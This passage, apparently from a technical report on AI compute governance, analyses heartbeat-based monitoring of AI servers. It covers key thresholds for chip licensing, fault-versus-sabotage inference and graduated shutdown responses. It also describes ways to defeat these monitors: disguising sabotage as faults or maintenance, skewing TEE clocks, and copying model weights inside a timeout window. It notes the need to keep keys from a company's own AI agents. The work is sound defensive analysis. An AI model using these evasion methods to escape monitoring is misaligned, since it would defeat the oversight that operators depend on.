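Sharing the keys reduces this danger but can't remove it. Suppose *n* parties hold keys and any *k* of them can approve a licence. An attacker needs *k* keys to issue false licences, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If seven governments hold keys and the threshold is five, an attacker must steal five keys, but any three governments can block every licence. Lowering the threshold to three swaps those two numbers. They always add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* makes theft harder but a blockade easier.

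If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key for embedded off-switches, the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft has limited effect, and keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup must also be guarded.

Petrie and Aarne discuss limiting the power of refusal by giving the chip a minimum level of service, perhaps at reduced speed, that nobody can revoke, so that owners would never lose their accelerators completely. The level would be hard to choose, because a generous one would weaken the rules and a very low one would be little better than no guarantee. If researchers found a security flaw in the guaranteed mode, nobody could force owners to install the fix.

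A company that monitors its own fleet avoids most of the political problem, since it already has the right to switch off its servers. It still has to protect the keys from intruders and its own AI agents, so it should keep them on machines that those agents can't reach. It also needs a tested way to restore service if the licensing system fails.

In the United States, lawmakers have concentrated on locating exported chips. Petrie and colleagues expected export rules to create demand for their technology, and cited a January 2025 framework that set security requirements for some data centres abroad. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the framework, and members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. As first written, the bill would require exported advanced AI chips to include a way to verify their location, but would not require a remote shut-off. Officials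 would still have to decide what to conclude when a chip stopped responding.

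## Timeouts under attack: telling a fault from sabotage, 2016 to 2026

Suppose a technician accidentally cuts the cable that carries one server's heartbeats, while an intruder makes a switch drop another server's heartbeats. After 25 seconds, the verifier can tell only that nothing has arrived from either server since its last valid heartbeat. Waiting longer makes it more certain that something is wrong, but doesn't reveal the cause.

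To tell a fault from sabotage, the verifier needs evidence besides the timeout, and it often has to act before that evidence arrives.

### Five signals and their innocent causes

Silence is one of several warning signs a verifier may detect. All can have innocent causes, but some are much harder to explain innocently than others.

| Signal | Innocent causes | What makes sabotage more likely |
|---|---|---|
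| Silence | Power loss, a crash, a broken cable or switch, an update | A tamper alarm at the same moment |
| Lateness | Congestion, a link running below its normal speed | Delay that grows steadily or affects only heartbeats |
| Invalid signature | A new key after a restart, a hardware error | Repeated attempts in one server's name |
| Repeated counter | A network that delivers a message twice, a restart | Two different messages with the same counter, both validly signed |
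| Changed measurement | A planned or faulty update | No update under way |

Lateness is common because network parts often slow down without failing completely. *MCCL* (2026) describes "gray failures", in which a component keeps working at reduced speed, sometimes for thousands of training steps. Inside a server, the link to a graphics card or network card can drop to less than a tenth of its normal speed without reporting an error.

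A signature check fails if even one bit of the message is wrong, so faulty hardware can cause an invalid signature. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) traced 37 interruptions of a training job at Meta to seven machines that had produced wrong numbers, in some cases without any error message. A better reason not to stop a server over an invalid signature is that anyone who can reach the verifier can send it a badly signed message in that server's name. If one such message were enough to stop server 417, an attacker could stop it without having its key or access to it. The verifier should discard the message and keep waiting for a valid one.

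A repeated counter is harmless if the two messages are identical. Some of the delivery systems that Spina and colleagues consider suitable for the MITRE draft guarantee at-least-once delivery, so they sometimes deliver a message twice. Two different messages with the same counter and valid signatures are far more serious, because either two machines hold the same key or the controller has returned to an earlier state without starting a new session. A software bug could cause such a rollback, but an operator should assume an attack until somebody finds the bug.

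### When an absence is evidence of tampering

Timing does provide evidence of one kind of attack. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) designed *DARPA* (Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks), a protocol for networks of small unattended devices, such as those on a factory floor. To extract a chip's secrets, an attacker usually has to switch the device off or carry it away, then open the chip's packaging. Ibrahim and colleagues assumed that this takes some minimum time, so if the interval between heartbeats is shorter, the device will miss at least one.

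Each device broadcasts a signed and dated heartbeat at a fixed interval. The other devices record it, and an administrator later collects their records. Let *h* be the interval, *s* the largest difference between any two clocks, and *d* the longest network delay. A device could send one heartbeat as early as the rules allow and the next as late as they allow, so the longest absence that leaves no gap is

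*h* + 2*s* + *d*.

With an interval of 10 seconds, clocks that agree to within 1 second and a maximum delay of 2 seconds, this comes to 14 seconds. Any physical attack that takes longer must leave a gap in the records.

If the records are complete, no device was absent long enough for anyone to open it, but a missing heartbeat doesn't prove that somebody opened one. The device may have crashed or lost its connection. Ibrahim and colleagues accept these false alarms because their priority is to avoid missing an attack.

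Their assumption is reasonable for attacks that open the chip, which take from several hours to weeks. Some attackers probe a chip while it runs, but they still have to switch it off first to remove the packaging. An operator worried only about such attacks could use a half-hour timeout, which would be longer than most network faults.

Other physical attacks don't require taking the device offline. An attacker can sometimes work out a key by measuring a running chip's power use or radio emissions, which takes from a few minutes to a day. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude these attacks from the protocol's guarantee and argue that somebody would probably notice the bulky equipment, but that offers little protection if the attacker owns the data centre. The memory attacks of autumn 2025 are a borderline case. Fitting a circuit board between the processor and its memory presumably requires switching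 the server off, but perhaps only for minutes, and the operator can call it maintenance.

The protocol also depends on accurate clocks. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat an early version by infecting the devices that kept the records and changing their clocks. Those devices would then accept a heartbeat that the attacker had forged after extracting the key. The remedy was a clock that software can read but not change.

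Later protocols kept the assumption. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), a survey, cites seven works that rely on it and finds that few protocols consider attackers who leave the device running. In a stricter successor, described in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017), a leader issues a new heartbeat in each period, and a device needs the previous heartbeat to obtain it. The devices also use the latest heartbeat as the key for all their communication, so a device that misses one period can't rejoin. This shuts out captured devices, but also healthy ones after a short outage or a single period of jamming by an attacker. The protocol has an extension to cope with outages and targeted jamming.

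None of this helps against an intruder who breaks in over the network, because the intruder can take over a running machine without interrupting its heartbeats.

### MITRE's rule in the example fleet

Spina and colleagues mainly consider intruders who use software, so they can't rely on a minimum absence. They treat silence as failure. If a machine stops supplying evidence, the relay that collects the results reports a failure for it. If the relay itself stops reporting, the verifier also stops trusting the machine. They recommend a window of twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes at their default of 60 seconds.

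In their framework, a machine loses the keys it needs to decrypt data after a failure, and they recommend replacing its software completely instead of repairing it in place. They also define a milder "alert" state, in which the machine keeps its access while staff investigate, but they treat silence as a failure rather than an alert.

With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the recommended window in the example fleet is 20 seconds. Suppose the network loses one heartbeat in 1,000 and nothing resends it. After a loss, the next heartbeat is due exactly 20 seconds after the last good one. If it takes even slightly longer to arrive than the last good one did, the window runs out first, which should happen about half the time. The fleet would lose 8,640 heartbeats a day and so have about 4,300 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds. Each time, a server would lose its keys because a heartbeat arrived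 a fraction of a second late.

Lengthening the window by one second, to 21 seconds, removes about 99.8% of the false alarms as long as delays stay well below a second. An alarm then requires two lost heartbeats in a row, which by the earlier calculation happens about 8.6 times a day. Twice the interval plus the longest normal delay would therefore be a good starting point for the timeout, while exactly twice the interval is a poor rule.

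Resending lost heartbeats also reduces false alarms. If the controller sends a second copy whenever the verifier doesn't acknowledge the first within two seconds, a false alarm occurs only when both copies are lost. With the original 20-second window, the fleet would have about 4.3 false alarms a day if losses were independent. But a fault that destroys the first copy may well destroy the second, and if one resent copy in ten is also lost, the fleet would still have 432 false alarms a day.

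Most of the delivery systems that Spina and colleagues list run over connections that automatically resend lost data, so a real deployment should do better than 4,300. But if a switch is down for a minute, neither a one-second margin nor a quick second copy will help, and interruptions longer than that are routine in AI clusters.

### How often AI servers fall silent

The best recent figures come from training jobs, whose operators record every interruption. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 in Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run. Faulty GPU memory was the largest single cause in the newer data, at 22.9% of interruptions, but it would not normally silence a separate controller.

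The causes most likely to look like a missing signal to an outside monitor are host maintenance (6.2%), operating system kernel faults (5.8%), reboots (5.6%) and failed switches or cables (5.3%). Together they account for about 0.5 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

Two other calculations give similar results. *From Detection to Recovery* records 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers, two of which left a server unreachable. That is about 0.6 unreachable-server failures a day per 1,000 servers, although with only two events the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. *MCCL* uses a hypothetical network link that lasts five years on average. If each of the 1,000 controllers had one such link, about 0.55 links would fail each day.

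None of these figures directly measures how often controllers fall silent. A controller on its own processor should survive a crash of the host's operating system, but its own firmware updates and faults can still interrupt it. It is therefore reasonable to assume a rate of 0.5 long silences a day for the fleet, where "long" means more than about five minutes, which excludes ordinary lost messages.

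### From a silence to a probability

The chance that a long silence is sabotage depends on how often sabotage happens, which nobody knows. Suppose sabotage silences one controller in the fleet every two years. Faults cause 365 long silences in that time, so the chance that any particular long silence is sabotage is 1 in 366, or about 0.3%.

Now suppose that the verifier has another piece of evidence, such as a tamper alarm. Bayes' rule gives the new probability. What matters is how much more often the evidence appears with sabotage than with a fault. If the alarm sounds in 50% of sabotage cases and 0.5% of faults, it is 100 times likelier under sabotage, and

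P(sabotage) = (1 × 100) / (1 × 100 + 365) = 21.5%.

Even with strong evidence, a fault is still the more likely explanation. Over two years, about 1.8 of the 365 faults would set off the alarm, while sabotage would set it off an average of 0.5 times.

| How often sabotage silences a controller | Chance of sabotage after a long silence | Chance with evidence 100 times likelier under sabotage |
|---|---|---|
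| Once every ten years | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| Once every two years | 0.3% | 21.5% |
| Once a month | 6.2% | 87% |

The last row may be more accurate for a company that gives many AI agents administrator rights, as the incidents OpenAI reported in October 2026 suggest. An operator can check whether a response makes sense across the whole range, but can't determine the right number by picking a convenient one.

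A shorter timeout makes each alarm weaker evidence of sabotage. With the 25-second window, lost heartbeats add about 8.6 alarms a day, or 6,300 over two years. The chance that sabotage caused a given alarm then falls from 1 in 366 to about 1 in 6,700.

Several weak pieces of evidence can together be as strong as one strong piece. If two observations are each ten times more likely under sabotage than under a fault, the pair is 100 times more likely, but only if they are independent. Log entries for a power cut and the restart that followed record the same event, so counting both would overstate the evidence.

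### Evidence that separates the causes

The state of the network link is often the quickest clue. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that some failures produce a separate warning before any timeout, such as the loss of the carrier, the steady signal on a connected cable. The carrier disappears at the switch if a cable is cut, but stays if an intruder has told the switch to drop heartbeats. Checking the carrier locates the problem but doesn't show whether it was deliberate, because a saboteur can also pull a cable.

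**Power and reset records** can show whether the controller lost power, restarted or kept running. They are most useful when they come from equipment the host can't control, such as the rack's power distribution unit. If the whole rack lost power at once, sabotage of one monitor is an unlikely explanation. If someone with valid credentials restarted only the controller, the operator can ask that person why.

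If 40 servers on the same switch stop sending heartbeats together, the switch is the most likely cause, but if only one stops, the fault is probably in that server or its cable, or someone has targeted it.

A second route to the controller can help tell a network problem from a controller problem. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* has physically separate networks for accelerators, storage and management. If a verifier receives nothing over the management network, it could send a fresh nonce by another route. A correctly signed answer shows that the controller is running and still has its key, so the problem lies in the first route. A missing answer is little help in finding the cause, because no reply would arrive from either a dead controller or a blocked one.

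The controller can also store the heartbeats it couldn't deliver and send them when the connection returns. If the counters continue without a gap and the stored output matches the hashes, the monitor probably kept working throughout. Stored heartbeats are weaker evidence than live ones, since an attacker who stole the key during the silence could have forged the whole series afterwards. The verifier should check the controller's attestation and tamper records before accepting them.

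Power companies face a similar problem, because a failed component and a cyberattack can produce the same readings. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) proposes comparing system logs and physical measurements with known patterns of faults and attacks. The paper tests the method on five cases from small-scale energy systems, including one that checks for a false classification. Five cases are too few to establish an error rate, but combining the two sources is sensible because an attacker would have to falsify both consistently to mislead the analysis.

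Diagnosis is slow even when nobody is trying to mislead the investigators. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, examined 26 cases in which a large training job hung. Infrastructure caused 21, and errors in users' code caused five. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and finding a GPU that silently miscalculated took more than eight hours of tests. Meta's automatic tool took less than five seconds per analysis and identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, but it doesn't explain why that server is holding up the job.

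### Attackers who imitate faults

A clever attacker will try to make sabotage look like a fault. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) warns that attackers can design attacks on physical systems to mimic faults, and that confusing the two leads to the wrong remedy. The simplest way to disguise an attack on an AI monitor is to wait for a real fault and attack then. In a fleet of 1,000 servers with more than two interruptions a day, the wait is short. Scheduled maintenance is even easier to use, because its time is known in advance.

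When saboteurs imitate faults, the same observation can support a different conclusion. Suppose half of all ordinary long silences affect every server on a switch. If saboteurs only ever silenced one server, a silence across the whole switch would rule out sabotage. If they always restart the switch to cover their tracks, that silence is twice as likely under sabotage as under a fault, which makes it weak evidence of sabotage.

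The verifier should therefore give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Logs on the host are nearly useless if an intruder may control the host. A tamper sensor with its own battery is better, and so is a power meter on separate equipment. The operator should also vary maintenance times where possible and require a new attestation after every planned outage, so that maintenance doesn't become a routine excuse for missed heartbeats.

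### Clocks that the host controls

Every timeout also depends on a clock. A trusted controller can have its own clock, but a TEE usually reaches timers and the network through the untrusted operating system, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of clock security.

*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) shows how an intruder can exploit this. The paper studies Intel's SGX, which protects a single program in a region called an enclave. In the Triad protocol, enclaves on several machines help one another keep time and sometimes consult an outside time server. Each enclave must first measure how fast its processor's counter runs. In the paper's implementation, it requests immediate replies from the time server to some messages and replies after one second to others, then compares how far the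 counter advances.

An intruder who controls the operating system can delay some of the replies. If the intruder adds a tenth of a second to only the one-second replies, the enclave treats 1.1 seconds' worth of counting as one second, and its clock runs about 9% slow. Adding the same delay to only the immediate replies makes the clock run about 11% fast.

The error can also spread between machines, because an interrupted enclave requests the time from its peers and adopts a peer's time if it is later than its own. One compromised machine could therefore move honest machines' clocks arbitrarily far ahead, and those machines would then pass the wrong time to others.

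A slow clock would make a monitor send its heartbeats late, and might make a local timeout last longer than intended. Using the clock in a TPM security chip may not solve the problem, because an attacker who owns the chip can make its clock drift by up to 32.5%. If the clock ran slow by that much, a ten-minute countdown could last almost 15 minutes. A fast clock would let an attacker use the earlier trick of collecting heartbeats dated in advance.

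*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more robust protocol. Enclaves still compare clocks, but they never adjust their own to match a peer's. They take the time from an outside server and measure how fast their clocks run over a longer period, such as 100 seconds, so that short delays can distort the measurement less. A machine that disagrees with the time server or with too many peers must stop giving out the time. The protocol tolerates attackers on just under half the machines. But it assumes that the attackers want the time service to keep working, so it doesn't prevent an intruder from causing silence.

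Newer TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, have better-protected clocks. Even so, the verifier should measure the timeout window on its own clock, starting when a valid heartbeat arrives. An intruder on the server can then delay or stop heartbeats, but can't lengthen the window.

### What a false alarm costs

Stopping one server can idle a whole training job. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after much effort to shorten it. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time was spent on useful training. They divided the job into groups so that the others could continue when one failed. The time lost to each failure fell to about three minutes, and useful training time rose to 80%.

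Smaller operators may take longer to recover. In *From Detection to Recovery*, median downtime was 1.9 hours when the system retried automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job by hand.

The table gives the share of the example fleet's computing time that a fail-closed verifier would waste if all 8,000 accelerators worked on one job and every alarm stopped it.

| False alarms | Ten minutes to recover | 1.9 hours to recover |
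|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a day | 0.35% | 4% |
| 8.6 a day | 6% | 68% |

By the same arithmetic, under a fail-closed rule, an attacker who can block one server's heartbeats for 25 seconds every ten minutes could keep the whole job from making progress without breaking into the server, the controller or the verifier. Spina and colleagues leave such disruption out of scope, because whoever controls the host can cause it anyway. But an outsider on the management network may not control the host, and a strict timeout would let them cause the same disruption.

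Fail-open monitoring lets a server keep running unmonitored until staff respond. If they take an hour, one server can perform eight accelerator-hours of computation, which is trivial compared with a large training run. But a 100 GB model file takes only four seconds to copy at 200 gigabits a second, the speed of the storage network in *From Detection to Recovery*. An attacker could finish copying it within the 25-second window, before either a fail-open or a fail-closed verifier detected a problem.

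A permanent limit on traffic leaving the data centre can prevent that, but no choice of timeout can. At 100 megabits a second, the same file would take more than two hours to send, which would give the verifier time to respond. The limit has to be on equipment that the host can't reconfigure.

### Acting before the cause is known

Stopping a server at the first silence is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is large enough compared with the loss the stop causes. The harm has to be about 366 times the loss if the chance of sabotage is 0.3%, and about five times if the chance is 21.5%. An operator can therefore begin with steps that cause little disruption, and keep the more disruptive ones for silences that last longer or come with stronger evidence of sabotage.

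For the example fleet, the steps might be as follows.

| Silence so far | Action | Cost if the cause is innocent | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | Send a challenge by a second route, block outside network access and stop issuing new credentials | Some outside requests fail | Keep computing and contact other servers in the data centre |
| 5 minutes | Pause the accelerators | The job waits and may have to restart | Very little, if the host can't undo the pause |
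| 30 minutes | Cut the power unless staff have found the cause | Unsaved work and the contents of memory | Run the same software after a restart, unless a boot check prevents it |

If losses are independent, the fleet would reach the first step about nine times a day and the second about once every two days. A tamper alarm, or two conflicting signed heartbeats, would justify going straight to the last step. Guillotine has no such intermediate steps and goes offline as soon as either side misses a heartbeat.

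The first block should not cut off the network between accelerators. *Leto* (2026) explains that a brief outage there can leave training processes stuck even after the connection returns. An operator who blocked all traffic after a harmless loss of heartbeats would therefore cause the job to fail. *Leto* also cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which 22.7% of failures needed only a restart on the same hardware, so replacing every server that stops sending heartbeats would waste many healthy ones.

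A pause disrupts a job less than a power cut because the work stays in memory. According to Wan and colleagues, the software that connects the accelerators may wait 30 or 60 minutes for an unresponsive machine before timing out, so a job might be able to resume after a shorter pause. After the timeout, the job will probably have failed anyway. Cutting the power then loses little extra computation, but it destroys evidence in memory that investigators may want to copy first.

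Each step needs equipment that still works when the controller is silent. A switch outside the server can block its network access, and a remotely controlled power supply can turn it off. Pausing is harder because today's servers generally need the host's cooperation. Until accelerators have a control that the host can't override, many operators will have to go straight from blocking the network to cutting the power. An authenticated watchdog like the one Xu and colleagues built would be a useful backup, since it resets the machine without receiving a command. If a service has to stay available, the operator could switch to a restricted version with no outside access, much as CIDER's safe mode keeps a lift running.

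When many servers stop sending heartbeats at once, blocking outside access for the whole group is a safer first response than automatically cutting their power or ignoring them. Staff can then decide whether to pause the work. An attacker who disabled one network switch could shut down the fleet if the verifier cut power automatically, or free it from monitoring if the verifier ignored the missing heartbeats.

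ByteDance uses a similar approach for ordinary faults, which Wan and colleagues summarise as "Prioritize rapid isolation, not precise localization". When quick tests can't find the faulty machine, their system removes a whole group of suspects and restarts the job without them, accepting that most are probably healthy. One job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training over three months. The system wasn't designed to catch saboteurs, but the same reasoning applies when a monitor goes silent. Whether the cause is a fault or an intruder, the workload is unmonitored, so it should lose its outside access until monitoring resumes.

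When heartbeats resume, the verifier should run further checks before restoring access, because an intruder may have used the gap to replace the monitor or steal its key. It should send a new nonce, check the controller's full attestation and compare the stored records with the evidence from other equipment. A server that passes can return to work within minutes, even if staff never find out why the heartbeats stopped. After a tamper alarm, somebody has to inspect the machine, because an attacker who has opened the hardware may be able to produce a valid attestation.
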